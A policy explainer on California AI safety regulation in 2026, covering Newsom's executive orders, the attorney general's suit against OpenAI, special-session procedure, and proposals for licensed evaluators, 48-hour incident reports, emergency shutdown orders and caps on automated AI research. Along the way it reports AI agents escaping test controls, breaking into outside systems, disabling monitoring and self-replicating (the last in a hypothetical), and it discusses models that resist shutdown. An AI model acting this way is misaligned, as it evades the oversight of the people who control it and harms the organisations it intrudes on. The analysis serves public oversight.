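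The Legislature had also delayed the start of enrolment by two years in the enacted law, from 1 January 2027 in the earlier version. Newsom's order shortens that delay by a little over half.

| Step | Deadline in the statute | Deadline in Newsom's order | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 813: publish the application requirements and approval criteria | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 | 8 months |
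| AB 1405: set up the register of AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 | 13 months |
| AB 1405: ban on unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged | None |

The ban is unchanged because it applies to private auditors, whose legal duties Newsom can't change by executive order. If the agency opens the register in December 2027, auditors will have 13 months to decide whether to join.

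The eight months gained on SB 813 may not lead to earlier approvals. The agency must publish its criteria by May 2027, but neither the law nor the order sets a date for approving the first organization. Both of Newsom's deadlines fall after he leaves office, so he won't be able to enforce them.

Still, the earlier dates could matter a lot if lawmakers later require audits. A law requiring developers to use state-approved auditors would achieve little until the state had approved some. Newsom's order moves those approvals earlier without waiting for the Legislature to decide.

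### The four questions

Newsom also told the agency to recommend changes to state law by 16 November, working with the Office of Emergency Services and national experts. He asked for advice on the "technical feasibility and potential efficacy" of each change, and said the recommendations had to cover at least four subjects.

**Evaluators inside the laboratories.** Newsom asked about requiring every large frontier developer to host independent verification organizations on its premises. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to let evaluators in, but they could withdraw that promise. The order pairs this permanent presence with "periodic" audits and evaluations, so it is unclear whether the evaluators would watch dangerous tests as they run.

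**Verified safety documents.** The next subject was independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. This would address ARI's main complaint about the law. Oddly, though, the order's wording would let an independent verification organization decide which standards were adequate for the check. That would give a private body, possibly one paid by the developer, considerable influence over how strict the law is. If developers could choose among several organizations, they might look for the one with the easiest standards.

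Newsom asked how the state could require a **kill switch** for frontier models and have an independent verification organization continually test that it works. He did not specify who could use it or what would justify using it. He also did not address models whose weights a company has published for anyone to download. The developer of such a model has no control over copies running on other people's servers.

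**Wider incident reporting.** The remaining question was how to close a gap in SB 53's reporting rules, which may not cover incidents such as the Hugging Face attack. This looks like the easiest of the four changes because the Legislature could make it by rewriting a definition. The other three rely on independent verification organizations, and California has not yet approved any. This explains why Newsom put the deadlines and the questions in the same order.

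In the week the recommendations were due, Newsom released them as an 85-page report. They remain advice until lawmakers act on them.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Newsom had told Politico that agencies might also use their existing powers. But the most forceful use of existing law against AI developers so far has been Attorney General Rob Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI. Newsom doesn't control Bonta, because California voters elect the attorney general separately from the governor.

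Some writers do think a governor can instruct the attorney general. Fox and Hounds Daily's *The Governor’s Supreme Executive Authority* (2018) argues that, historically, the attorney general's judgment is subordinate to the governor's. SCOCAblog's *A Governor Probably Can Stop Capital Cases by Executive Order* also favours a strong governor, but accepts that an attorney general could resist by citing their independent election. Whichever view is right, Bonta brought this suit. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, he said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic and called the work "a top priority". His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October and filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court the following month.

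The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. Its title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. This is consistent with how hard it is to bring the Hugging Face attack under SB 53's reporting rules.

In the unfair competition claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents were escaping. He also alleges that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission.

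To prove a public nuisance, the state must show an effect on a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet, and that this danger outweighs the social value of the tests. This claim looks harder to win than the one about misleading statements, because it depends largely on damage that might happen. A judge can assess the misleading-statements claim by comparing what OpenAI promised with what it did.

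Beyond its allegations about Hugging Face, the complaint describes agents that entered foreign government databases holding sensitive health information, and others that gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. Bonta's figure of 80 incidents comes from OpenAI's own count of the times it lost control of agents during testing, and nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes.

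Bonta also cites OpenAI's early October disclosure that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That conduct is closer than the Hugging Face attack to the deception category in SB 53's reporting rules.

Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to make changes, return money or property it acquired through unfair competition, and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), a win for the state would likely mean compulsory monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

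He also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which could amount to very little. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one. Even so, the changes to OpenAI's testing and the loss of profits would probably matter more to the company.

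OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published technical and independent reports since the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions or goals. The Los Angeles Times reported that OpenAI had earlier promised tighter controls on agents and "more isolated" test environments. These measures overlap with what the state wants, but OpenAI can revise its own safeguards whenever it likes, whereas a court could punish it for breaking an order.

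Pusateri's complaint that the suit singles out OpenAI has some merit. Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations' systems, and Bonta had been examining both companies but sued only OpenAI. But the complaint is about fairness, and it does little to rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own testing.

No court has ruled on any of the claims. If Bonta wins, the orders will bind only OpenAI. Other developers will be free to test as they did before unless he sues them too or the Legislature changes the law.

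### The order announced for December

On Tuesday 1 December Newsom said at a Politico event in San Francisco that he would issue another executive order the following week. By 5 December he had not signed it or published a text, so its contents are known only from his own description. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reports that the order would be "amplifying" bills that four lawmakers had drafted from the November recommendations. Agencies would "fast-track their administrative work" so they could start carrying out the new laws as soon as the Legislature passed them.

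This would go further than the September order, which sped up laws already enacted. Agencies can prepare for a law that doesn't exist yet by consulting experts, drafting application forms or working out how many staff they would need, but they can't enforce it. Money may also limit them. Even under AB 1405, which has been enacted, the agency can spend the fees it collects from auditors only after the Legislature appropriates them. And if lawmakers rewrite the bills, as they did AB 1405, agencies will have to redo some of the early work.

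When a questioner asked whether he was trying to influence the incoming administration, Newsom bristled and said he was doing his job by leading his own administration. If he signs the order in the week of 7 December, he will have at most four weeks to supervise it before Becerra takes office and can keep, change or withdraw it.

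## How does a special session work, and how soon could its laws take effect?

Imposing new legal duties on AI companies requires a vote of the Legislature, and a governor can call a special session to seek that vote outside the usual timetable. Article IV, section 3 of the state constitution, as printed in the California State Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California*, grants this power: "On extraordinary occasions the Governor by proclamation may cause the Legislature to assemble". Lawmakers can ask the governor for a session, as the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, points out, but they cannot call one themselves.

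The constitution doesn't define "extraordinary occasion," and governors have interpreted the phrase broadly. Capitol Weekly's *What you should know about California special sessions* counts 35 sessions over 30 years, on subjects including prison construction, water and tax reform. Eight came in 2009 and 2010, when the recession had badly damaged the state budget. Given these precedents, AI safety would easily qualify.

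### What the governor controls

The governor controls a special session mainly through the wording of the proclamation that calls it. The Legislature can pass laws "only on subjects specified in the proclamation", apart from expenses and incidental matters. A proclamation on the safety of frontier models would allow bills on both incident reporting and emergency shutdown, but one limited to incident reporting would rule out a shutdown bill. The governor can also amend the proclamation after the session has started, according to the California Budget & Policy Center, a research group in Sacramento.

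Each house's Rules Committee decides whether a bill fits the proclamation, and courts have given lawmakers some leeway in interpreting it. The California Globe cites *Sturgeon v. County of Los Angeles* (2010), which involved a session called to address the economy and streamline government. Lawmakers had used that session to require counties to keep paying judges' employment benefits, and the court held that the requirement was within the session's scope.

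Once lawmakers assemble, they control most of the process. They don't have to pass anything or even hold a vote. Governor Jerry Brown called two special sessions during the 2015–16 Legislature, and the one on transport funding produced nothing. The governor can't end a session. It closes when both houses adopt a resolution to adjourn, or on 30 November of the next even-numbered year at the latest.

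It is less clear whether lawmakers have to meet. Capitol Weekly's guide states that the Legislature must convene once the governor calls a special session. But the lobbyist Chris Micheli, an expert on the Legislature's procedures, told KVCR (2024) that there is no way to enforce this. In 2024, the Senate refused Newsom's call for a special session. KQED reported that the Senate leader's office argued that a governor may call a session but only the Legislature can convene it, while Newsom's staff said the session had already begun.

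No court settled the argument. David Carrillo, a constitutional law expert at the University of California, Berkeley, told CapRadio (2024) that Newsom could sue but the case would probably outlast the session. He also said judges dislike telling a legislature how to run its internal business. He thought the dispute was "not really a legal problem" and needed a political solution.

### Votes and waiting periods

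A bill needs the same number of votes in a special session as in a regular one. The constitution requires a majority of each house's whole membership, which is 41 of the 80 Assembly members and 21 of the 40 senators, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

A special session can move faster, though, because one of the constitution's main waiting periods applies only to regular sessions. Under that rule, neither a committee nor the full house may hear or act on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the house vote to waive the wait (60 votes in the Assembly or 30 in the Senate). Special-session bills are also exempt from the regular calendar's deadlines.

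This saves less time than it seems to, because the wait for a regular bill begins when a member introduces it, even if the Legislature then goes into recess. The new Legislature first meets on 7 December 2026 and returns on 4 January, according to KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session*. A regular bill introduced on 7 December could have its first hearing on 7 January, three days after lawmakers return. The main advantage of a special session is that lawmakers could work in December.

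Two other safeguards apply in both kinds of session:

- Each house must read a bill by title on three separate days, unless two-thirds of its members waive this.
- The final text must be public for at least 72 hours before a vote. Lawmakers can shorten this only if the governor has declared an emergency and asks them to, and two-thirds of the house agree.

The 72-hour rule makes late amendments costly, because any change to the text restarts the clock.

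Section 10 of the same article, reproduced in City of Bakersfield's *ARTICLE IV LEGISLATIVE*, bars either house from passing most bills on or after 1 September of an even-numbered year, with exceptions that include urgency statutes. Read literally, this would prevent a special session in December 2026 from passing an AI bill by simple majority before January. Lawmakers do not seem to apply the rule to special sessions, since Capitol Weekly's guide, written just before a session due to open in December 2024, treats a simple majority as enough. An opponent of a new AI law might still raise the rule in court.

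### Immediately, or three months later?

Two accounts published in late 2026 differ on when a special-session law would take effect. Wolffe reported that Newsom preferred a special session because it would let AI laws "take effect immediately". Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, told listeners that such a law could not take effect until about three months after the session ended.

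Wiblin is right about the general rule. Under article IV, section 8, a law passed in a special session "shall go into effect on the 91st day after adjournment". Newsom's staff applied this rule in March 2023, when he signed a law on oil company profits. *Governor Newsom Signs Gas Price Gouging Law* (California Governor's Office, 2023) gave its effective date as 26 June, the 91st day after that session ended.

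Wolffe's statement is true only of the four kinds of law that the constitution exempts from the wait. Three of these call elections, levy taxes or fund the state's usual running costs, so an AI safety law would have to be the fourth kind, an urgency statute. Urgency statutes also take effect immediately when passed in a regular session. Newsom may have had urgency bills in mind, but the two-thirds vote, not the special session, would let them take effect immediately.

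An urgency statute must be necessary for the "immediate preservation of the public peace, health, or safety", and the bill must include a section stating the facts that make it necessary. Each house votes separately on that section and on the bill, and both votes need two-thirds of the membership (54 in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate). Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass an urgency statute without Republican votes. Wiblin worries that the higher threshold would make the strongest rules harder to pass, because a small group of skeptical Democrats could demand a weaker bill in return for their votes.

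An urgency statute also may not create or abolish a state office, change an office's duties, or grant special privileges or vested rights. A bill that set up a new AI regulator could therefore violate these limits. Whether giving an existing agency more work would change an office's duties is open to argument. Lawmakers could reduce the risk by putting the rules for companies in an urgency bill and the changes to state government in a separate bill.

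The 2023 oil law passed the Senate 30–8 and the Assembly 58–19 (S&P Global, 2023), more than two-thirds in each house, but it still had to wait for the 91st day to take effect. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications (2023) had marked the bill as non-urgent. Its supporters may not have used the urgency route because the bill created a new division within the state's energy commission.

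The three-month delay gives opponents time to pursue a referendum, in which voters decide whether to keep a law the Legislature has passed (Micheli, 2024, *Frequently Asked Questions About California Special Sessions*). Urgency statutes are not open to referendum, so an AI company could use one to challenge an ordinary special-session law but not an urgency statute.

### One bill on four calendars

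Suppose lawmakers pass the same AI safety bill by different routes. In the first two cases below, they pass it in a special session that adjourns on 20 December 2026. In the others, they pass it in the regular session and the governor signs it on 1 March 2027.

| Route | Assembly votes needed | Senate votes needed | Takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Special session, ordinary bill | 41 | 21 | 21 March 2027 |
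| Special session, urgency statute signed on 20 December | 54 | 27 | 20 December 2026 |
| Regular session, ordinary bill | 41 | 21 | 1 January 2028 |
| Regular session, urgency statute | 54 | 27 | 1 March 2027 |

An ordinary bill from the special session would take effect on 21 March, the 91st day after adjournment. The 11 days left in December, 31 in January and 28 in February make 70, and 21 days in March bring the total to 91.

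An ordinary bill from the regular session takes effect on the first 1 January after a 90-day period that starts when it becomes law. A bill signed on 1 March 2027 would therefore take effect on 1 January 2028, the same day as one signed in September 2027. Passing an ordinary AI bill by March would give agencies and companies more time to prepare, but the law would not take effect any sooner.

A special session would therefore bring an ordinary bill into force more than nine months sooner. That could matter a great deal to people who share Wiblin's view that AI systems might be able to do nearly all the work of designing their successors as early as the summer of 2027. A law would be in place by then if it took effect in March, but not if it took effect in January 2028.

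But the special session matters much less if two-thirds of each house support the bill. An urgency statute signed on 1 March would take effect 20 days before the ordinary special-session law, even though lawmakers would have finished work on it more than two months later.

The governor's signature does not start the 91-day count. In the example, the governor would have 12 days to sign or veto a bill that reached him on 20 December. The 12th day is New Year's Day, so the deadline would move past the holiday and the weekend to Monday 4 January, the day Becerra takes office. If neither Newsom nor Becerra had signed or vetoed the bill by then, it would become law without a signature. Signed or unsigned, the law would take effect on 21 March.

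The countdown to a law taking effect starts only when both houses have voted to adjourn the special session. If the Assembly voted to adjourn and the Senate did not, the session would stay open. If it lasted beyond 2 October 2027, an ordinary bill would take effect later than if it had passed in the regular session. At the latest, the constitution would close the session on 30 November 2028, and the law would take effect on 1 March 2029.

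A law can take effect before it requires anything of companies, because lawmakers can write later start dates into it. SB 813, for example, gives the state a year after it takes effect to publish its criteria for auditors. A special session could therefore make evaluators' duties law by March, but there might still be no evaluators working inside AI companies by then.

### Newsom's earlier special sessions

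Newsom has called three special sessions, and all of them eventually produced laws.

| Subject | Called | Law signed | Time from call to signature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oil company profits | 30 November 2022 | 28 March 2023 | 118 days |
| Gasoline supply | 31 August 2024 | 14 October 2024 | 44 days |
| Legal defence against the Trump administration | November 2024 | Early February 2025 | About three months |

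Newsom called the first session after gasoline prices reached a record $6.42 a gallon. He wanted lawmakers to pass a penalty on oil companies for price gouging (California Governor's Office, 2022). The session opened on 5 December 2022, but he did not reach a deal with legislative leaders until 20 March 2023 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom and Legislative Leaders Strike Deal*, 2023). He signed the law eight days later. Reaching the agreement took 110 of the 118 days from call to signature.

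He also got less than he had asked for. The law let the state's energy commission cap refiners' margins and penalise those that exceeded the cap, but it imposed no penalty itself. Two months after he signed it, commission staff were still planning how to decide whether to set a cap, according to the California Energy Commission's *Backup Materials for Agenda Item No 11* (2023). A governor could easily run into the same problem with AI, for example if a session called to require emergency shutdown only let an agency consider requiring it.

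In August 2024, Newsom proposed letting the state require refiners to keep a minimum stock of fuel. Assembly members told him they needed more time, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs a law*. On 31 August, the last day for regular business, he called a special session on gasoline, and the Assembly opened it that evening.

Mike McGuire, the Democrat who led the Senate, refused to bring senators back. He had publicly warned Newsom that the Senate would not support an autumn session. CapRadio reported that neither house of the California Legislature had refused a governor's call before.

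Within a week, McGuire had become willing to convene the Senate if the Assembly first agreed on a bill and sent it over, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Senate rebellion against Newsom appears to subside* (2024). The Senate adopted rules for the session on 7 October, according to the California State Assembly's journal (2024). Newsom signed the bill a week later, according to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to prevent gas price spikes* (2024).

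McGuire supported the legislation, so the dispute was less serious than it looked. He said the Senate had the votes to pass it in August and objected to returning for it in the autumn. Newsom therefore mainly needed the Assembly to finish its work, which probably explains why this session was his fastest despite drawing the most public resistance.

Newsom scheduled both the third session and the oil session for the first day of a new Legislature, and each took at least three months to produce a signed law. An AI session opening on 7 December 2026 would follow the same pattern, but his term ends four weeks later. Even if it took only 44 days, as the gasoline session did, its law would not be ready until 20 January, more than two weeks after he left office.

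Newsom has also used the possibility of a special session to pressure lawmakers. On 13 August 2025, he told supporters of a regional electricity grid plan that he would call "special session after special session" to get his energy priorities passed, according to two people at the private meeting, one of whom called the remark flippant (von Kaenel, 2025, *Newsom floated special session to deal with energy priorities*). Asked about it in September, his spokesperson said Newsom was still trying to reach deals before the regular session ended on 12 September. He never called a special session on energy.

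In 2024, CalMatters suggested that Newsom's threat of an autumn session on gasoline might be a negotiating tactic. His office said a session would be unnecessary if lawmakers passed his proposal in time. This kind of threat works best while lawmakers can still avoid being called back by passing the bill in the regular session. In 2026, the deadline for passing regular bills had already gone by when Newsom raised the idea of an AI session.

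Three sessions are too few to give reliable odds, and none of them dealt with AI. But they suggest that a governor can call a session without an agreement and still get a law if he has months to negotiate. Newsom had at least two years left in office each time. Leaders who disliked his proposals could delay negotiations, but they could not expect to put them off until he left.

In December 2026, legislators could wait for Becerra, so an AI session called by Newsom would have little chance of producing a law he could sign unless they had reached an agreement beforehand. If they had, it might succeed even in four weeks, since the oil bill needed only eight days once leaders had settled its terms. Newsom seems to accept that he needs their agreement. In November he was ready to go ahead with a session if legislative leaders were willing, according to KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last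 six weeks in office* (2026).

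## What would lawmakers be asked to pass?

Newsom's recommendations are in a report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. It carries the date 16 November, the deadline in his September order, and he released it two days later. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, credits a panel of experts with drawing up the recommendations. The experts have a smaller role in Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), according to which the Government Operations Agency developed the report and consulted them and the Office of Emergency Services. The four experts were:

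- Jason Goldman, a former Google and Twitter executive who went on to be the first person to hold the post of chief digital officer at the White House;
- Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation;
- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, who ran the White House science office for part of Joe Biden's presidency;
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute.

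Newsom's office does not list any of them as currently working for an AI developer. Reich complained that there was "more oversight of the cafeteria offering sandwiches" to a developer's staff than of its models, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The report is not legally binding, so companies and lawmakers can ignore it. Its main proposals would need a new statute, and lawmakers could drop or weaken parts of the report when they turn it into bills.

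The agency also limited itself to catastrophic risk, leaving out job losses, automated discrimination and harm to children's mental health. According to CalMatters, the coauthors argue that a system of qualified auditors testing for catastrophic risk would make it easier to test for other harms. That seems right for licensing and access, but the auditors' skills would transfer less well, since a team that can test whether a model escapes its controls may know little about hiring discrimination.

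### Compared with SB 1047 and SB 53

The agency would bring back much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024 and add powers that SB 1047 did not contain.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the safety rules | The developer, which must use reasonable safeguards | The developer | The state sets minimum standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Continuing checks by state-licensed organizations |
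| Usual deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 48 hours |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its model down | No requirement | Tested plan, and the state can order a shutdown |
| Limits on release or development | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | A court can make further development depend on proof of compliance |
| Automated AI research | No specific rule | No specific rule | Quarterly reports, and the state can impose a cap |

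The California Legislature's *SB 1047* relied heavily on the word "reasonable". According to the California Assembly, developers would have written their own safety protocols before training and then adopted reasonable safeguards. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. A company and the attorney general could have disagreed in good faith about whether a risk was unreasonable, and a judge would have had to decide.

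State standards could be much clearer than that if they named a test and a pass mark. But a standard that required only "adequate" containment would repeat the vagueness Greenhut criticised in SB 1047.

### Standards written by the state

SB 53 lets each large developer choose its own safety thresholds and requires it to follow them. Under the agency's plan, the state would set minimum standards for safety, security and transparency that apply throughout a model's training, development and use. A company could still exceed the minimum, but it could no longer comply by writing a lenient framework.

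Newsom's office says these are standards that "all AI companies must follow", but other accounts are narrower. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* applies them only to major developers of advanced models, and Wiblin, who supports the plan, refers to every large frontier company. The narrower version is more plausible. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he thought it would burden basic uses of AI, and standards for every AI company would cover a start-up that sells an appointment-booking tool.

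The state could save time by referring to national and international standards, as the agency suggests, instead of writing every rule itself. According to Wiblin, the agency cites the work of Guidelight AI Standards approvingly. Lawmakers would need to decide what happens when an outside body revises a standard that the law refers to. If California's rule changed automatically, a private organisation could loosen the law without a vote, but keeping the old version could leave the state enforcing a test that the newest models had made obsolete.

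### Evaluators: access, pay and proof

SB 813 lets California approve independent verification organizations but doesn't require anyone to hire one. The agency would require every large frontier developer to accept continuing scrutiny from these organizations. The organizations would need a state licence, full access to the people and information relevant to their work, and enough access to the models to test them. They would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings.

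This arrangement improves on Newsom's September order, which suggested that the organizations might decide which standards were adequate. They would still have considerable influence, because the design of a test affects how hard it is to pass. If a standard requires that a model cannot escape a sealed computing environment, one evaluator might give a single agent an hour to try, while another might give hundreds of agents a week. The attack on Hugging Face involved many agents sharing what they found, so a system could have passed the first test but failed the second.

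An evaluator that the company can replace also has less reason to design a hard test. The METR employee who told senators about "soft pressure" from the laboratories was describing this problem. The agency recommends that the state be able to revoke the licence of an organization that lacks independence or technical expertise. It also wants California to consider assigning evaluators to companies itself.

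Having the state assign evaluators looks like the stronger remedy, because an evaluator would no longer need the company's goodwill to get its next contract. But the agency only asks the state to consider this, so a bill could follow the report's advice and still let developers choose their own evaluators.

Companies would apparently keep paying for the evaluations, since the agency proposes a surcharge on the fees. The surcharge would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster meant to widen access to AI. A 10% surcharge on $50 million of fees, for example, would raise $5 million a year. But it would make each additional test 10% more expensive, giving developers a reason to test less under a law meant to encourage thorough testing. The state could avoid this by fixing the amount of testing in advance or by charging developers according to their revenue.

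**There may not be enough evaluators.** Wiblin warns that the field does not yet have enough qualified people to audit every laboratory in depth. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know how to test a frontier model have worked for a company that builds one, or may want to work for one. A shortage would also weaken the threat to revoke an evaluator's licence, because the state would hesitate to remove an organization if only three could do the work.

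Lawmakers could start with the most capable models and add others as more evaluators qualify. They would also have to pay for state agency staff who can understand the unredacted findings, since regulators could not act on them otherwise.

The proposal would also shift the burden of proof to companies. When the attorney general sues under SB 53, the state ordinarily has to show that the company broke the law. Under the proposal, if a company couldn't show that it was complying, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. For a company with billions in revenue, that would be a far greater threat than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

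How severe this would be depends on what the standards require companies to prove. A developer can easily show that it ran a test, stored its model weights securely or rehearsed a shutdown, but it may be impossible to show that a model will never deceive its operators. Even OpenAI's chief scientist does not think any laboratory has solved alignment well enough to keep developing AI at full speed. If a standard required such proof, a company could follow every known precaution and still have to stop. Lawmakers may want that result, but they should choose it openly and not leave it to the wording of a technical standard.

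### Reports within 48 hours

The agency would close the gap in SB 53 that probably allowed the Hugging Face attack to go unreported. A developer would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone. The deadline for most reports would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

The change in what companies must report matters more than the change in how quickly they must report it. In 2026, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own two days after its monitoring raised the alarm, so under a 48-hour deadline the state would have learned about the attack little or no sooner than the public did.

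The broader definition could have alerted the state more than a month before the attack. An OpenAI team noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and if that counted as loss of control, a report would have been due by early June. The state would still have had to recognise that the access was important, which OpenAI's own staff did not.

The reporting deadline would presumably still run from when the developer discovers an incident, as it does under SB 53. This gives companies a reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. Anthropic found its own models' break-ins only because it reviewed old test records, about three months after the earliest break-in. Evaluators with access to a company's records could reduce this problem by searching those records themselves.

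A wider rule could also produce a lot of reports. OpenAI alone counted 80 losses of control in testing, and other developers would presumably file reports too. The Office of Emergency Services would need a way to distinguish a brief escape from an attack in progress. It would also have to accept incomplete first reports, because few companies could fully explain an event like the Hugging Face attack in two days. OpenAI took more than five weeks to publish its full account of that attack. A short first notice followed by a detailed report would suit both the companies and the office better.

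The agency also wants to extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, so that the state can hear about incidents a company has missed or kept quiet. SB 53's protections also leave out a company's current engineers who have no safety duties, and this change alone would not cover them.

### Shutting a model down

Each developer would need a tested emergency shutdown plan, and an independent evaluator would check it. The developer would also have to look for ways the plan could fail, by having people try to defeat it. Wiblin gives three examples of failure: the model resists shutdown, it copies its weights elsewhere, or outsiders get access to the shutdown controls.

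The first of these has become less speculative since OpenAI disclosed that its internal agents could disable monitoring. If those agents could also reach the shutdown controls, the plan might fail in the emergency it was meant for. A convincing test would therefore run a model in an isolated environment and give it some opportunity to interfere, since shutting down an idle model would prove much less.

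The company would normally remain responsible for stopping the model, but the state could order an immediate shutdown if the company failed to act. Johnson's article describes a power for the state to step in when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, although the headline suggests a power to block new releases.

UA.News sets out how an order would work:

1. State officials need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans will lose control.
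2. They choose the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat.
3. The order takes effect at once. The developer can challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction.
4. The state withdraws the order when the imminent danger has passed.
5. The Office of Emergency Services investigates, draws lessons and updates its safety guidance.

For the first step, lawmakers would need to define "compelling evidence" and decide whether a serious risk of losing control has to be imminent. They could borrow the standard of "clear and convincing evidence", which SB 53 already requires of employers in whistleblower cases. If the risk doesn't have to be imminent, officials could use an emergency power against a danger that might be a year away. Wiblin describes the power as applying only to imminent dangers, which is easier to defend.

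If the order takes effect before a judge reviews it and officials have wrongly stopped a model, the company and its customers lose the use of it until a court intervenes. Requiring officials to persuade a judge first would leave the public exposed to any real danger during the wait. An order that takes effect at once makes sense for agents that can attack many systems within hours, provided the court hearing follows within days. But this part of the plan is also the most likely to provoke a due process challenge.

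### One incident, from discovery to an order lifted

Suppose the proposals become law and are fully working by May 2027. On Monday 3 May at 9 a.m., an engineer at a large frontier developer discovers that the company's AI research agents have started extra copies of themselves. The copies run on servers that the company rents for other work and does not monitor. The copies have injured nobody, and the agents have not falsified any records.

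The company stops the copies it can find and lets the original agents continue. On Thursday, an evaluator finds that more copies have entered the control system of a regional water supplier. The company's managers refuse to stop the model because they believe they can remove these copies without interrupting their research. On Friday, the state orders them to stop it. By the following Wednesday, the company has removed every copy and the evaluator has confirmed the removal.

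| Date | Event | Current law | Under the proposals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 May | Engineer finds the copies | Probably no report, because there is no injury or deception | Company must report by 9 a.m. on 5 May |
| 6 May | Evaluator finds the water system intrusion | No evaluator has to be there | Evaluator gives the state its full findings |
| 7 May | Company refuses to stop the model | State has to ask a court to intervene | State can order a halt at once |
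| 8–12 May | Company contests the order | There is no order to contest | Company obeys while it asks a court to suspend the order |
| 13 May | Danger has passed | There is no order to lift | State lifts the order |
| Afterwards | State reviews the incident | No review required, since no report was due | Office of Emergency Services investigates and updates its guidance |

The discovery on 3 May would probably not justify a shutdown order, because the company was responding and no catastrophe looked imminent. The intrusion into the water supply and the refusal to stop would be grounds for one. Even then, the state would have to consider a narrower measure, such as cutting the agents off from the internet. It could also leave the company's customer products running if the danger came only from an internal system.

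Under current law, the attorney general could claim that the agents were a public nuisance and ask a judge for an emergency order, which might take only a few days. But he would first have to learn about the incident, and the company might not have to tell him. In the Hugging Face case, Bonta filed suit about four months after the attack.

The example favours the proposals in two ways. The evaluator notices the intrusion quickly, whereas OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack only after it had ended. The copies also run on servers the company rents. If the agents had moved to a stranger's computers, an order against the developer might not stop them, and the state would need some power over whoever ran those computers.

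### Measuring automated AI research

AI companies already use AI systems to help develop new ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told US senators in September that AI writes almost all the code at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) says both companies plan to automate the whole research process. Humans would then be like a board of directors, relying on AI-written explanations to understand what their company was doing.

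The agency recommends requiring companies to report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. It also recommends giving the state authority to cap that share. Any cap would come later and could be above zero, so the proposal is milder than a ban on recursive self-improvement, which is how Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI described it, according to Newsroom America.

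Computing power is sensible to measure because a company knows how many chips it has and which jobs run on them, and an evaluator can inspect the records. But somebody has to decide which jobs count as AI doing AI research, and Wiblin warns that the law needs a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips. Its research agents run on 5,000 of them, and the experiments those agents design and start use another 25,000. The company would report 5% if the law counted only the agents, and 30% if it also counted the experiments. A 10% cap would have no effect under the first definition, but would require the company to cut this work by two-thirds under the second.

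The company could also have an employee approve each experiment and then classify it as human research. Newsom's office defines recursive self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". If a cap used that wording, a single click of approval might be enough to avoid it. But a rule that counted any work involving AI-written code would cover nearly everything these companies do. A workable definition would probably have to depend on who chose the experiment and whether a person understood it well enough to reject it.

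Safety research raises a similar problem. An AI system that looks for flaws in another model is doing AI research, and few people would want the state to discourage that work. But if the law exempted safety research, companies would have a reason to call more of their work safety research. A single experiment can show both how to make a model more reliable and how to make it more capable.

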